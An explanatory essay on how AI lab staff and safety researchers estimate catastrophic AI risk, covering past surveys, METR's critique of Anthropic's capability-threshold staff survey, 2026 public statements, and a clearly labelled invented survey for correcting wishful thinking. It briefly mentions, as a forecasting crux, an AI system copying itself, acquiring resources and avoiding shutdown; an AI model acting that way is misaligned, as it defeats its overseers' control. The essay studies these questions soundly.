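In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, an AI risk group, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included current and recent staff of OpenAI, and staff of MIRI, DeepMind, two university research centres and Open Philanthropy, a funder of such work. Forty-four people, or about 38%, replied.

In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. In the other, they estimated the likelihood of the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers varied widely. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

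Answers also varied by employer, though nobody listed DeepMind. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, answers from the five MIRI respondents had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, while those from OpenAI respondents had a mean of 21% and a median of 26%. Answers from the 17 people who named no employer had a mean of 45% and a median of 35%.

Loyalty to the company could have lowered the OpenAI answers, and commitment to a cause could have raised the MIRI ones. Selection could also explain the gap, as it could among AI researchers at large, or colleagues could have persuaded each other. The figures show only that safety researchers at different organisations disagreed widely.

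Bensinger acknowledged that some respondents knew he considered the risk high, which may have influenced them. Another survey, with 75 respondents from an overlapping group of organisations, found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should if anything have raised the estimates. Fewer of its respondents came from MIRI, but this explains only part of the gap, because removing MIRI's five respondents from Bensinger's sample lowers its mean from 40% to about 35%. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger's respondents wrote in a number, while the others chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested that low answers were normal.

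Several of these specialists had trouble giving a single number. One gave ranges, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second, and Bensinger left that person off his chart. Many others said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently after more thought.

The survey also tested Bensinger's 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description (58%) did so. Opinion may have shifted since 2017, and the sample was small, but he thought the result cast some doubt on his prediction.

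### Conjecture's staff in 2023

Conjecture (2023), a London company that works on AI safety, surveyed its employees in April 2023 and received 23 responses. It asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 70% and the mean 59%. When it asked about AI in general, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody gave an answer below 10% to either question.

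The question about control used almost the same words as one in the AI Impacts surveys, where the median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. Most of the 60-point gap must therefore come from differences in who answered rather than in wording.

When the results came out, a reader objected that Conjecture's founders started it expecting advanced AI to arrive soon, and that organisations attract people who agree with their leaders. The survey would then give roughly these numbers whether or not the danger was real. The reader said the same answers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. That seems right, and the objection applies equally to claims of bias, because hiring people who already put the risk at 70% would produce the same median.

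Conjecture's employees were also estimating a risk that they were trying to reduce. The company says their answers took account of safety work, including their own, and would presumably have been higher without it. An employee who overrates her own research could therefore give a lower probability of extinction than her colleagues while being just as alarmed about AI itself. Respondents complained most about the lack of a time limit. Conjecture suspects that they had roughly this century in mind, but it didn't check.

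Conjecture employees estimated when AGI would arrive by adjusting a probability curve in a tool from Metaculus, the forecasting platform. Eighteen gave usable answers. Their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2035, and most chose either 2030 or 2035. The Metaculus community's median was 2031, and Conjecture thinks the employees probably anchored on it.

Employees' curves differed more than their medians. Their upper quartiles, the years by which they gave AGI a 75% chance of having arrived, ranged from 2029 to 2300. At least one person therefore had a median no later than 2035 but saw a 25% chance that AGI would take more than 270 years. Such a belief can be coherent, but Conjecture warns that people probably concentrated on the median and may not have noticed where the ends of the curve fell.

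### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic has asked its employees whether new models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the safety policy that applied to these models, once a model could do this, the company had to adopt stricter security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. The employees' answers became part of the evidence on whether a new model had reached that threshold.

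Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a survey in which a small group of technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They took notes, estimated how much it raised their productivity, and said whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Opus 4.5, recruiting mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool most. The best account of the Claude Opus 4.6 survey is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions.

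| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | None said yes | Below the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None said yes, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Below the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 11 chose "unlikely" at first, and 4 more did so after the company contacted them; 1 never answered directly | Below the threshold |

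For the two earlier models, Anthropic treated the survey as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half the participants said the model would replace a junior colleague and the median productivity gain was less than threefold. This test was lenient, because Opus 4.5 could have passed even if eight of the 18 participants had said yes.

Whether the result exceeded the limit also depended on the choice of average. The median participant thought Opus 4.5 had doubled her productivity, which is below the limit, but the mean improvement was 220%, or slightly more than a tripling, which would have exceeded it. A median is a sensible choice when a few people give extreme answers, but the people reporting the largest gains may be those who have learned to use the model best, and their experience could show what others will soon be able to do. The six numerical estimates for Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 15%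 to about 100%, with a median of 25%.

Anthropic relied more on these opinions as its models improved. Opus 4.5 reached or nearly reached the limits on most of the company's automated tests, so passing them no longer ruled much out. By Opus 4.6, according to METR, the company relied primarily on its survey of 16 people.

METR found several features of that survey that could make the model look less capable. The survey's title included the security level at issue, and its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table headed with a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer was a chance below 50% that the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its supporting software. Employees who put that chance at 45% or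 at 0.1% would therefore have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody contacted the other 11, so the follow-up could correct misreadings that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. This could bias the final count toward low risk even if every conversation was fair. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it objected to Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly said so.

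METR's criticisms give good reasons to expect a bias, but they don't measure one. No one asked the 16 employees whether they hoped the model would fall below the threshold. Some may have wanted an easy release and others the stricter security. METR did agree that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing. A cautious reader might therefore discount METR's agreement slightly, but has little reason to discount its criticism.

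### Felt and measured speed-ups

METR doubts that staff can judge how much AI helps them, partly because of a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own software projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 40%).

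These developers did not work for AI companies, but the trial is useful here because it compared what people believed about AI with what happened. The developers' estimates were far too favourable to AI, but the trial doesn't show that this was because they wanted AI to help. Outside experts whom METR asked to predict the result also expected a substantial speed-up, although they never used the tools in the trial. A widely shared expectation would explain both groups' mistakes, and it could have shaped how the developers remembered their own work. Writing code with AI may also take less effort, which people could mistake for taking less time.

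If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, their productivity estimates are too high, and the models are further below the company's threshold than they appear. The faults in the Opus 4.6 survey would instead make staff understate what a model can do. Nobody knows the size of either error, so an analyst can't assume that they cancel. The same caution applies to a larger survey from August 2025, in which 132 of the company's engineers and researchers reported an average productivity gain of about 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Counting the code they produced wouldn't show whether that estimate is right, because AI can make code longer without getting more done.

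METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that 57 developers took part, ten of them from the first trial, and that METR offered $50 an hour instead of $150. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) concludes that the data gave an unreliable signal. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) explains that a main reason was that developers had come to depend on AI so heavily that they were unwilling to work without it. Their preference for AI therefore affected who took part in the experiment, whether or not it affected anyone's beliefs. If the people who refused were those who gain most from AI, the remaining data will understate its benefit.

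METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. However, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. It is unknown whether developers still misjudge their speed by as much.

### The public estimates of autumn 2026

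In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon then told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term unless development slows soon, and that staff still at the company were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

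Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published interviews with current and former AI lab staff on frominside.ai. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half and compared it to a coin toss.

Hubinger and Nanda both gave a lower limit without an upper one. Taken literally, "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. A speaker who expects hostile questions has a reason to name a figure she is sure the true risk exceeds, which may be well below her best estimate. Readers can easily mistake the lower limit for the estimate. The Los Angeles Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* presents Hubinger's lower limit as the estimate.

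The other statements are even harder to put on a common scale. Coxon's "strong chance" is conditional on a failure to slow down. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or perhaps everyone's death. That may describe his belief more accurately than a number would, but it can't be averaged with Irving's 50%.

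The speakers also selected themselves, or Palisade selected them. According to SMARTmania, Palisade openly acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. It had released 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Such a sample is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. If, for example, the companies employed 5,000 researchers and only 2% of them put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, that would still be 100 people, enough for more than four such series.

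The interviews do show that some well-informed staff hold these views and will defend them under their own names. Criticising an employer in public usually has drawbacks for the employee, so flattery is unlikely to explain what they say. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind even encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But a sincere employee can still have a biased belief, and some speakers may gain standing among colleagues who share their concern.

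Coxon also said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans. Bensinger's failed prediction about his colleagues is a reason to want a survey before accepting such claims about what others believe. People who work on safety talk mostly to each other, and frightened colleagues may be more likely to confide in someone who shares their fears.

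### Staff who are not convinced

The BBC also found laboratory staff who disagreed with the warnings. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's reporting, describes conversations with people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fear was exaggerated because Coxon had offered few details and little evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

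Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and has since founded a safety research company, said the mockery arose partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone is old, and employees had not suddenly come to believe it the week before. He described experts' views as much more nuanced than the debate suggested and pointed to concrete problems, such as users getting round a model's safety restrictions.

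None of the sceptics in this account gave a probability, so it is unclear how far they disagree with the people who are alarmed. Someone can deny that catastrophe is inevitable, as Fraser did, and still give it a 10% probability. The sceptics are as self-selected as the people in the videos, and an analyst could suspect their motives just as easily. Jain's company, for instance, has a reason to stress the kinds of risk it can work on. The two groups show that laboratory staff disagree, but without a random sample it is impossible to tell from them which view is more common.

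A petition gives a better idea of how many staff hold a view, though only about what they want. According to Ghaffary, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies called in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow the pace of development. They gave no probabilities, so one may have signed because she thinks extinction has a 50% chance and another because she thinks even a 1% chance is far too high. The petition also recorded a preference about policy, not outcomes, and nearly all of the signatories' colleagues presumably want humanity to survive as much as they do. On extinction, employees probably differ less in which outcome they want than in what they would lose from a high or low estimate, which neither the petition nor any of the surveys measured.

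## Designing a survey that exposes the bias, and using its results

A survey team can ask respondents about events that will be settled within a year and on which their wishes differ, then wait for the outcomes and check whether people gave higher probabilities to what they wanted. The team can't make this comparison for extinction itself because almost nobody wants it, but it can work out how much a bias of the size it found would change respondents' estimates of catastrophe. No one appears to have run such a survey on AI staff and outside experts, so the results below are invented.

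### Building the questionnaire

The team has to define the catastrophe first, because people who picture different events will give different numbers regardless of which outcome they prefer. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One commenter on the institute's summary thought this definition covered about a quarter of the AI takeovers they would call existential catastrophes, since AI systems might seize control of a growing economy and leave many people alive. The study's sceptical participants gave a median of 0.12% under the institute's definition, but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. If two groups read a vague question in these two ways, an analyst could mistake the difference between their estimates for bias.

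Here the team asks for the probability that, before 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and tells respondents to assume the precautions they actually expect companies and governments to take. A reader explained why this matters in a comment on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Analysts can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody does anything, but there would be no AI if nobody did anything.

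Respondents say how likely each event is and how much they want it, on a scale from −3 to 3. A random half answer the preference questions first. Someone who has just written that she dreads an event may adjust her estimate, and someone who has just called it likely may understate how much she minds. If preferences and estimates correlate more strongly in one order than in the other, the question order has created part of the correlation. To randomise the preferences as well, the team could attach a prize to a few questions by coin flip, as in the basketball experiment.

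Each probability question accepts a single number, a range or no answer. Respondents with only a rough belief then don't have to pick a single number, a choice that hope could influence unnoticed. The team tells respondents that a range should include every probability they find reasonable, so that people's ranges mean roughly the same thing. The team counts how many people in each group decline to answer, because if the most worried shareholders skip the question about catastrophe, the remaining answers will make shareholders look calmer than they are.

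Respondents also report the kind of organisation they work for, the value of any AI shares relative to their salary, whether their funding depends on concern about AI risk, and whether they have published an estimate. Without this information, an analyst might mistake the effect of working at a particular company for the effect of hope. A few of these answers together could identify someone on a small team, so an outside body should hold the records and report only broad categories.

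The short-term part has 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law will pass, a company will delay a model, or a test score will exceed some level. Half the events would be good news for AI companies and half would be bad news, so that a general tendency to overestimate the probability of any event named in a question isn't mistaken for wishful thinking. Everyone receives their score on the same closing date, even if an event happens early, because the Metaculus results suggest that early rewards can push forecasts up.

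Finally, the team publishes its analysis plan before it sees the answers, since with this many groups it could otherwise keep comparing them until it found a difference. Within each question, it compares people who wanted the event to happen, people who wanted it not to happen and people with no preference, so every group's average covers the same 40 events.

### An invented set of answers

Suppose 400 people reply, and 18 of the 40 events (45%) happen. The average probabilities are as follows, with ranges entered at their midpoints.

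| Group | People | Wanted the event | No preference | Did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with shares | 120 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| Staff without shares | 80 | 49% | 45% | 41% |
| Outside experts | 200 | 48% | 45% | 42% |

People with no preference were right on average, but with only 40 questions, the share of events that happened could easily have been 37% or 53% by luck. That luck doesn't affect the gaps between the columns. The gap is 14 points among shareholders and 6 among outside experts. One-sided information could explain the shareholders' gap, if people who want an event mostly read reasons to expect it. Better information alone wouldn't explain it, because it would raise their estimates only for events that went on to happen.

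Suppose also that the shareholders' gap is 16 points when they state their preferences first and 12 when they give probabilities first. The order of the questions then matters somewhat, but most of the gap remains even when probabilities come first.

For the long-term question, the analyst averages the lower and upper ends of each group's ranges, treating a single number as a range with no width. To correct for hope, she uses the short-term answers about unwanted events. Shareholders who didn't want an event gave it 38%, while those with no preference gave it 45%. These are odds of 0.61 and 0.82, so she multiplies the shareholders' odds by about 1.33 to undo the shift. This raises their upper end on the long-term question from 10% (odds of 0.111) to 12.9% (odds of 0.148). If people instead overstate the probability of catastrophes because catastrophes are so bad, she should divide by the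 same factor.

| Group | Declined | Stated range | Corrected for hope | Corrected for a severity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with shares | 30 of 120 | 2% to 10% | 2.7% to 12.9% | 1.5% to 7.7% |
| Staff without shares | 10 of 80 | 4% to 20% | 4.7% to 22.7% | 3.4% to 17.5% |
| Outside experts | 12 of 200 | 3% to 15% | 3.4% to 16.6% | 2.7% to 13.5% |
| Average of the groups | | 3% to 15% | 3.6% to 17.4% | 2.5% to 12.9% |

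The team should report 3% to 15% as its main result and give the other two ranges as the results under each assumption. Both corrections are small compared with the width of the ranges. After the correction for hope, the shareholders' estimates are still well below their colleagues', so hope of the measured size would explain little of the difference. The team should also report that a quarter of the shareholders declined to answer, since their views could change that group's result more than either correction does.

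### Why the correction may not carry over to extinction

The analyst assumed that hope multiplies the odds by a constant. The short-term answers fit equally well with the assumption that hope subtracts 7 percentage points from shareholders' estimates. Correcting for hope raises the lower end of their range from 2% to 2.7% under the first assumption, but to 9% under the second. Questions with answers near 45% can't show which assumption is right. Testing the first assumption at the low end would mean showing that events people rate at 2% happen 2.7% of the time, which would take roughly 2,000 unrelated questions.

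The bias could also be larger for extinction, because the evidence is more ambiguous and nobody will check the answer. It could point the other way, because underestimating a catastrophe seems more dangerous than underestimating the chance of a product delay. Since hardly anyone is indifferent to extinction, the team has no neutral group for comparison.

Accurate short-term forecasts are little help in deciding which long-term estimates to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers, although their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a similar problem with data. A trend fitted to the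 deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the ones people are worried about.

### Payment, anonymity and other remedies

The team can pay for accuracy on the 40 short-term questions but not on the question about 2100. Judging by the inflation surveys, the football fans and the dot-counting task, payment corrects careless or insincere answers better than it corrects sincere wishful thinking. To help tell these apart, the team could pay only a random half of respondents. If the shareholders' 14-point gap fell to 5 points among those paid, much of it probably came from careless or insincere answers rather than from belief.

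Anonymity should help if people fear their employer or want to impress an audience. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI staff give different probabilities when nobody can identify them, so the argument for anonymity relies on their accounts of pressure. Anonymity may also increase wishful thinking, if people curb it when they expect someone to check their answers against what happens. Giving each respondent a private code would let the survey team score her forecasts and send her the results without learning her name.

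Another remedy is to have respondents consider the opposite of what they believe. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston had people evaluate research on the death penalty. They judged it less one-sidedly when they had to consider how they would have rated the same study if its results had favoured the other side. Telling them to be unbiased did not have that effect. This remedy suits cases where hope distorts how a person interprets a safety test. But imagining a catastrophe in detail may make it seem more likely, so the team should ask for reasons on both sides, in random order.

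Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about questions nobody can grade. Each respondent predicts another group's answers and earns more the closer she comes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, in tests on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. They doubt it would work for extinction, because it requires that extra effort bring people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, a forecaster could start from those and barely adjust them. If the same hope influences both groups' answers, she also earns more by letting it influence her predictions.

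The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people in that tournament who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. They may have been better judges of risk, or, if most participants gave low probabilities, they may have found others' views easier to predict because they shared them.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

The tournament also paid people to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a smaller, more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to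 put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100.

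The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how policymakers and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than the debate. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

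One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between the median pair from opposite groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Despite their different estimates, both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.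 These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics were evidently willing to predict bad outcomes, but hope for their own survival could still have lowered their estimates for this century, since a disaster centuries away threatens nobody now alive. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible influence but didn't measure what participants wanted.

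Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about which side was more likely to be biased. One argued that people who warn of catastrophe would be among the most important in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters for their low estimates. So neither group can serve as a neutral standard.

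Debate changes some minds in other settings. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. But people may change their minds because of social pressure, or may honestly keep their original view, so a survey team can't measure bias by whether people change their minds.

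### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that an extinction probability can't justify doing so. With no comparable past events and no tested model, a forecaster can only point to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record would reveal even large errors about rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it, while another knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, telling the two apart reliably by their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts.

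That number is so large because few of the events are rare. A tester who used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events. Probably none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. The test would still show only how she handles rare events in general, so it would not answer the objection that AI extinction resembles nothing in her record.

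Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials read the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% risk estimate as a techno-optimist's, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. When they republished the essay in 2026, they wrote in a preface that estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. They do support forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

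One reader objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. Supporters of forecasting add that officials who avoid numbers will use words such as "negligible", which conceal the same guesses and mean different things to different people. A forecaster can also say which events would change her estimate, so a government knows what to watch for even if the estimate is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. People who think the danger is grave will reply that waiting also imposes a risk on others without their consent.

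Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey average can't justify a burdensome restriction by itself. But choosing policies that work across a range requires some idea of the range, which a survey can help provide. In the invented survey, all three versions of the overall range lie above 2% and include 10%. If officials accept those ranges, correcting for hope wouldn't change the decision of a government that would act at 1%, and it wouldn't settle the decision of one that would act only at 10%.

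### Asking about evidence as well as probability

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He calls the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe Belief. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. If you judged only by the sides you had seen, you would estimate the probability as 1/3.

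The distinction matters when an official combines experts' answers. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose first that each is certain of no catastrophe to the extent of the remaining 85% and 80%. Multiplying their answers gives

both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

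Under Yager's rule, the official treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Under Dempster's rule, she discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2%.

If the remaining 85% and 80% instead represent ignorance, the experts no longer conflict, and Belief becomes 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. The same two answers therefore give a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

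Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and gives about 17% in the case without ignorance. He acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts have less practice judging the strength of evidence than stating probabilities.

The extra questions could show where people differ, but they wouldn't remove a bias, since someone who hopes to avoid a catastrophe may also overrate the evidence against it. Lohn calculates that the two groups in the 2023 collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their initial probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. In that case, the sceptics would have seen much stronger evidence against catastrophe, and the concerned group would have been almost entirely ignorant. He thinks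 the groups' stated reasons point to a difference in Belief as well, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.
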